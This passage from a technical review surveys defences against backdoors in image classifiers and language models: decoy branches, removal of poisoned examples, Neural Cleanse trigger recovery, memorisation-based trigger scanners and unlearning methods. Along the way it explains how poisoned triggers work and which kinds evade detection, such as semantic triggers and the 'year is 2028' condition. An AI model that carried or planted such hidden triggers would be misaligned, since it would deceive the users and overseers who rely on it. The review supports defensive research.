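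Zhu and colleagues report that the main network eventually learns the backdoor as well unless something prevents it, so they add four terms to the loss. Two push the branches towards different features and different predictions for the same picture. The third pushes each branch away from the features the other learned for the same class in the previous epoch, and the fourth keeps the shallow branch close to its own earlier features. For each picture, the average also gives more weight to the less certain branch, which lets the main network learn benign pictures that the shallow branch has already learned.

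The table shows attack success rates in the main network on CIFAR-10:

| Version of the defence | Patch | Blended picture | Warping (WaNet) | Dynamic | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss terms | 99.9% | 98.5% | 92.9% | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| Without the term for the shallow branch's earlier features | 0% | 0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| All four terms | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0% |

The complete defence also worked on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 96.2% to 0.01%. Clean accuracy fell from 75.2% to 74.4%. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 27% longer than usual.

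In the first row, a decoy alone hardly protects the main network, so simplicity can explain which branch learns the trigger first but not which one retains it. Warping and the Dynamic attack needed all four loss terms, probably because a shallow branch takes longer to learn a varied or subtle pattern. Zhu and colleagues also attribute the shallow branch's head start to the trigger's consistency and to an attention layer in that branch that concentrates on a small part of the picture. The experiments with the loss terms do not separate these causes from simplicity.

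The assumption fails when a shallow branch cannot recognise the trigger, for example because the trigger depends on the meaning of a scene. Zhu and colleagues expect more semantically complex triggers to be harder to capture. Two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence failed to get past it, but both used faint pixel patterns that no longer evaded the defence when a new network was trained from scratch.

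### Feature strength: removing the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues measured a feature's strength by the effect of adding one more training example that contains it. Their defence looks for the group of examples that supports the strongest feature and removes those examples from the data.

The defender first needs to know how each training example affects the model's output on every other example. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated this from 100,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each picture, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin on that picture from which pictures were in the training half. A weight of 0.03 for picture j in the formula for picture i means including j raises the margin on i by about 0.03. With 50,000 pictures, there are 2.5 billion weights.

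Poisoned pictures raise one another's margins because they share the trigger and the label. The strength of any group's common feature is therefore approximately

s ≈ (average weight of group members) − (average weight of all other pictures)

where both averages use the formulas for pictures in the group. If a poisoned picture adds 0.03 to the margin of another and a benign picture adds 0.001, the strength is 0.029.

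The researchers proved that the group with the highest value is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the linear formulas are accurate and the trigger is stronger, by a sufficient margin, than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. The theorem also assumes that the defender knows how many examples are poisoned and can find the best group of that size. Finding that group is far too slow in practice, so the actual algorithm uses a shortcut that the guarantee does not cover. It starts with random groups of several sizes and swaps pictures in and out as long as this raises the value. It then removes the pictures that end up in these groups most often, usually 10% of the data.

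In eight experiments with dirty-label and clean-label patches, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 10.7% and 75.6% before the defence. It rose to between 83.1% and 85.1% afterwards, about the same as on clean pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

Khaddaj and colleagues also checked the assumption itself. In seven experiments, a randomly chosen poisoned picture had a higher estimated trigger strength than a randomly chosen benign one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, the dirty-label attack with almost no measurable trigger strength, the figure was 60.9%, rising to 99.3% once the networks trained on less of the data. The researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew which pictures were poisoned, so a real defender could not make this check.

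The results show that a trigger can have a stronger effect than any natural feature of similar frequency, but they do not explain why. A rival method, which looks for examples that do not help the model classify the rest, did equally well on the dirty-label attacks. But on one clean-label attack, it raised accuracy on triggered pictures to only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the strongest-feature method.

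A trigger violates the assumption if some natural feature is stronger, or if the backdoor is so well established that more examples no longer matter. An unpoisoned dataset also has a strongest feature, so the method would remove benign pictures from it, perhaps of something rare that the model needs to recognise.

### Small size: Neural Cleanse

The defences described so far need the training data. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) instead start from a finished classifier and some correctly labelled test pictures. They reason that a backdoor gives every input a short route to the target class, so an unusually small change should be enough to make the classifier assign pictures of all other classes to that class.

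For each class t, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which specifies how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It minimises

ℓ(F(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁, where x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

over many pictures x at once. The first term rewards patterns that produce class t, and the second penalises the total size of the mask. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still flips more than 99% of the pictures.

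The search finds one pattern per class, and the method looks for an unusually small one. Suppose the patterns for ten classes have sizes of 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 68, and the median distance from it is 6.5. Multiplying 6.5 by 1.4826 gives 9.6, an estimate of the standard deviation that a single outlier barely affects. The smallest pattern is 56 below the median, so its anomaly index is 56 / 9.6 = 5.8. The method treats an index above 2 as suspicious.

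In the main test, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Grosse and colleagues later found small universal patterns in unpoisoned networks too, so finding a small pattern doesn't prove there was an attack.

The recovered patterns support the claim that networks learn only part of a trigger. For one face recogniser, the planted square covered 576 pixels and the recovered mask had a total size of 171. The recovered pattern was also good enough to repair the networks. The researchers put it on a fifth of a small set of training pictures, kept the correct labels and trained for one epoch. The planted triggers then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time. After training on benign pictures alone, the four backdoors planted by data poisoning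 still worked more than 93% of the time. (Alternative triggers may survive such a repair, as Abad and colleagues argue.)

A trigger's small size is partly the attacker's choice, so the method's success is weaker evidence about how models learn than the patterns it recovers. In a traffic-sign network that used 32-pixel-wide images, detection failed once the planted square was more than 14 pixels wide. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had a backdoor, because small patterns were then no longer unusual. A trigger that works only on certain classes requires a separate search for each pair of classes. Triggers spread over the whole input may have no compact pattern to find. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) recovered a compact, removable trigger in about 71% of its test settings and used ordinary benign fine-tuning for the rest.

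### What carries over to language models?

Anti-backdoor learning does not transfer easily to pretraining. A language model usually reads each document about once, so a defender can't compare losses on the same example across epochs. Low loss can also fail to identify poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack used documents containing random tokens, which no model can predict. If those tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000, the average loss on them can't fall below ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4, however well the model has learned the backdoor.

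In fine-tuning, the order of learning may be reversed, so that the model learns the task before the trigger. This is plausible because a pretrained model already has most of the features the task requires. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a defence that restricts the model's capacity, the number of epochs or the learning rate, and reports that it works against triggers made of words or sentence structures. Stopping early can help only if the model learns the task first.

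Decoys have transferred better. *Setting the Trap* (2023) attached a small classifier as a decoy to the lower layers of pretrained language models, which contain enough information to recognise a trigger but too little about meaning to do the real task. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, describes a newer method that does not need classes. Researchers add several specialised blocks to a model, steer the backdoor into one of them during fine-tuning and then switch that block off. In most tests on four model families, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

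Searching each output class for a small trigger is impractical when the output is free text, because a five-token output from a vocabulary of 32,000 already has about 3 × 10²² possibilities. Filters that look for words associated with one label are similarly limited, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that they work only for text classification.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with a scanner based on a different claim about learning, that models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often contains fragments of training data, so the scanner collects recurring strings and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger makes the output less varied and unlike the model's usual output,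 and the model directs little attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger. Because an approximate trigger can also activate a backdoor in a language model, the scanner does not need to find the exact one.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with backdoors that insert insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, so these results do not show whether models memorise poison equally well from one pass through pretraining text.

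The memorisation claim seems weaker for triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 texts from the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to the trigger. Even knowing the target behaviour may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the behaviour to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028", and succeeded in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

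Other defences rely on the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, which can also weaken the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tested the idea on eight backdoors, including language switching and fixed sentences, and found that removing one can also remove others. If this holds widely, defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger.

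Other methods remove the directions in which fine-tuning has changed a model's weights most suspiciously. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% in every setting, while benign fine-tuning left the rate above 83% for five of six attacks on one of the models. But a suspicious direction may not come from a backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) removed the dominant direction from a clean add-on that had taught a model to give short replies. The average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, so the removal had erased much of what the benign training had taught.
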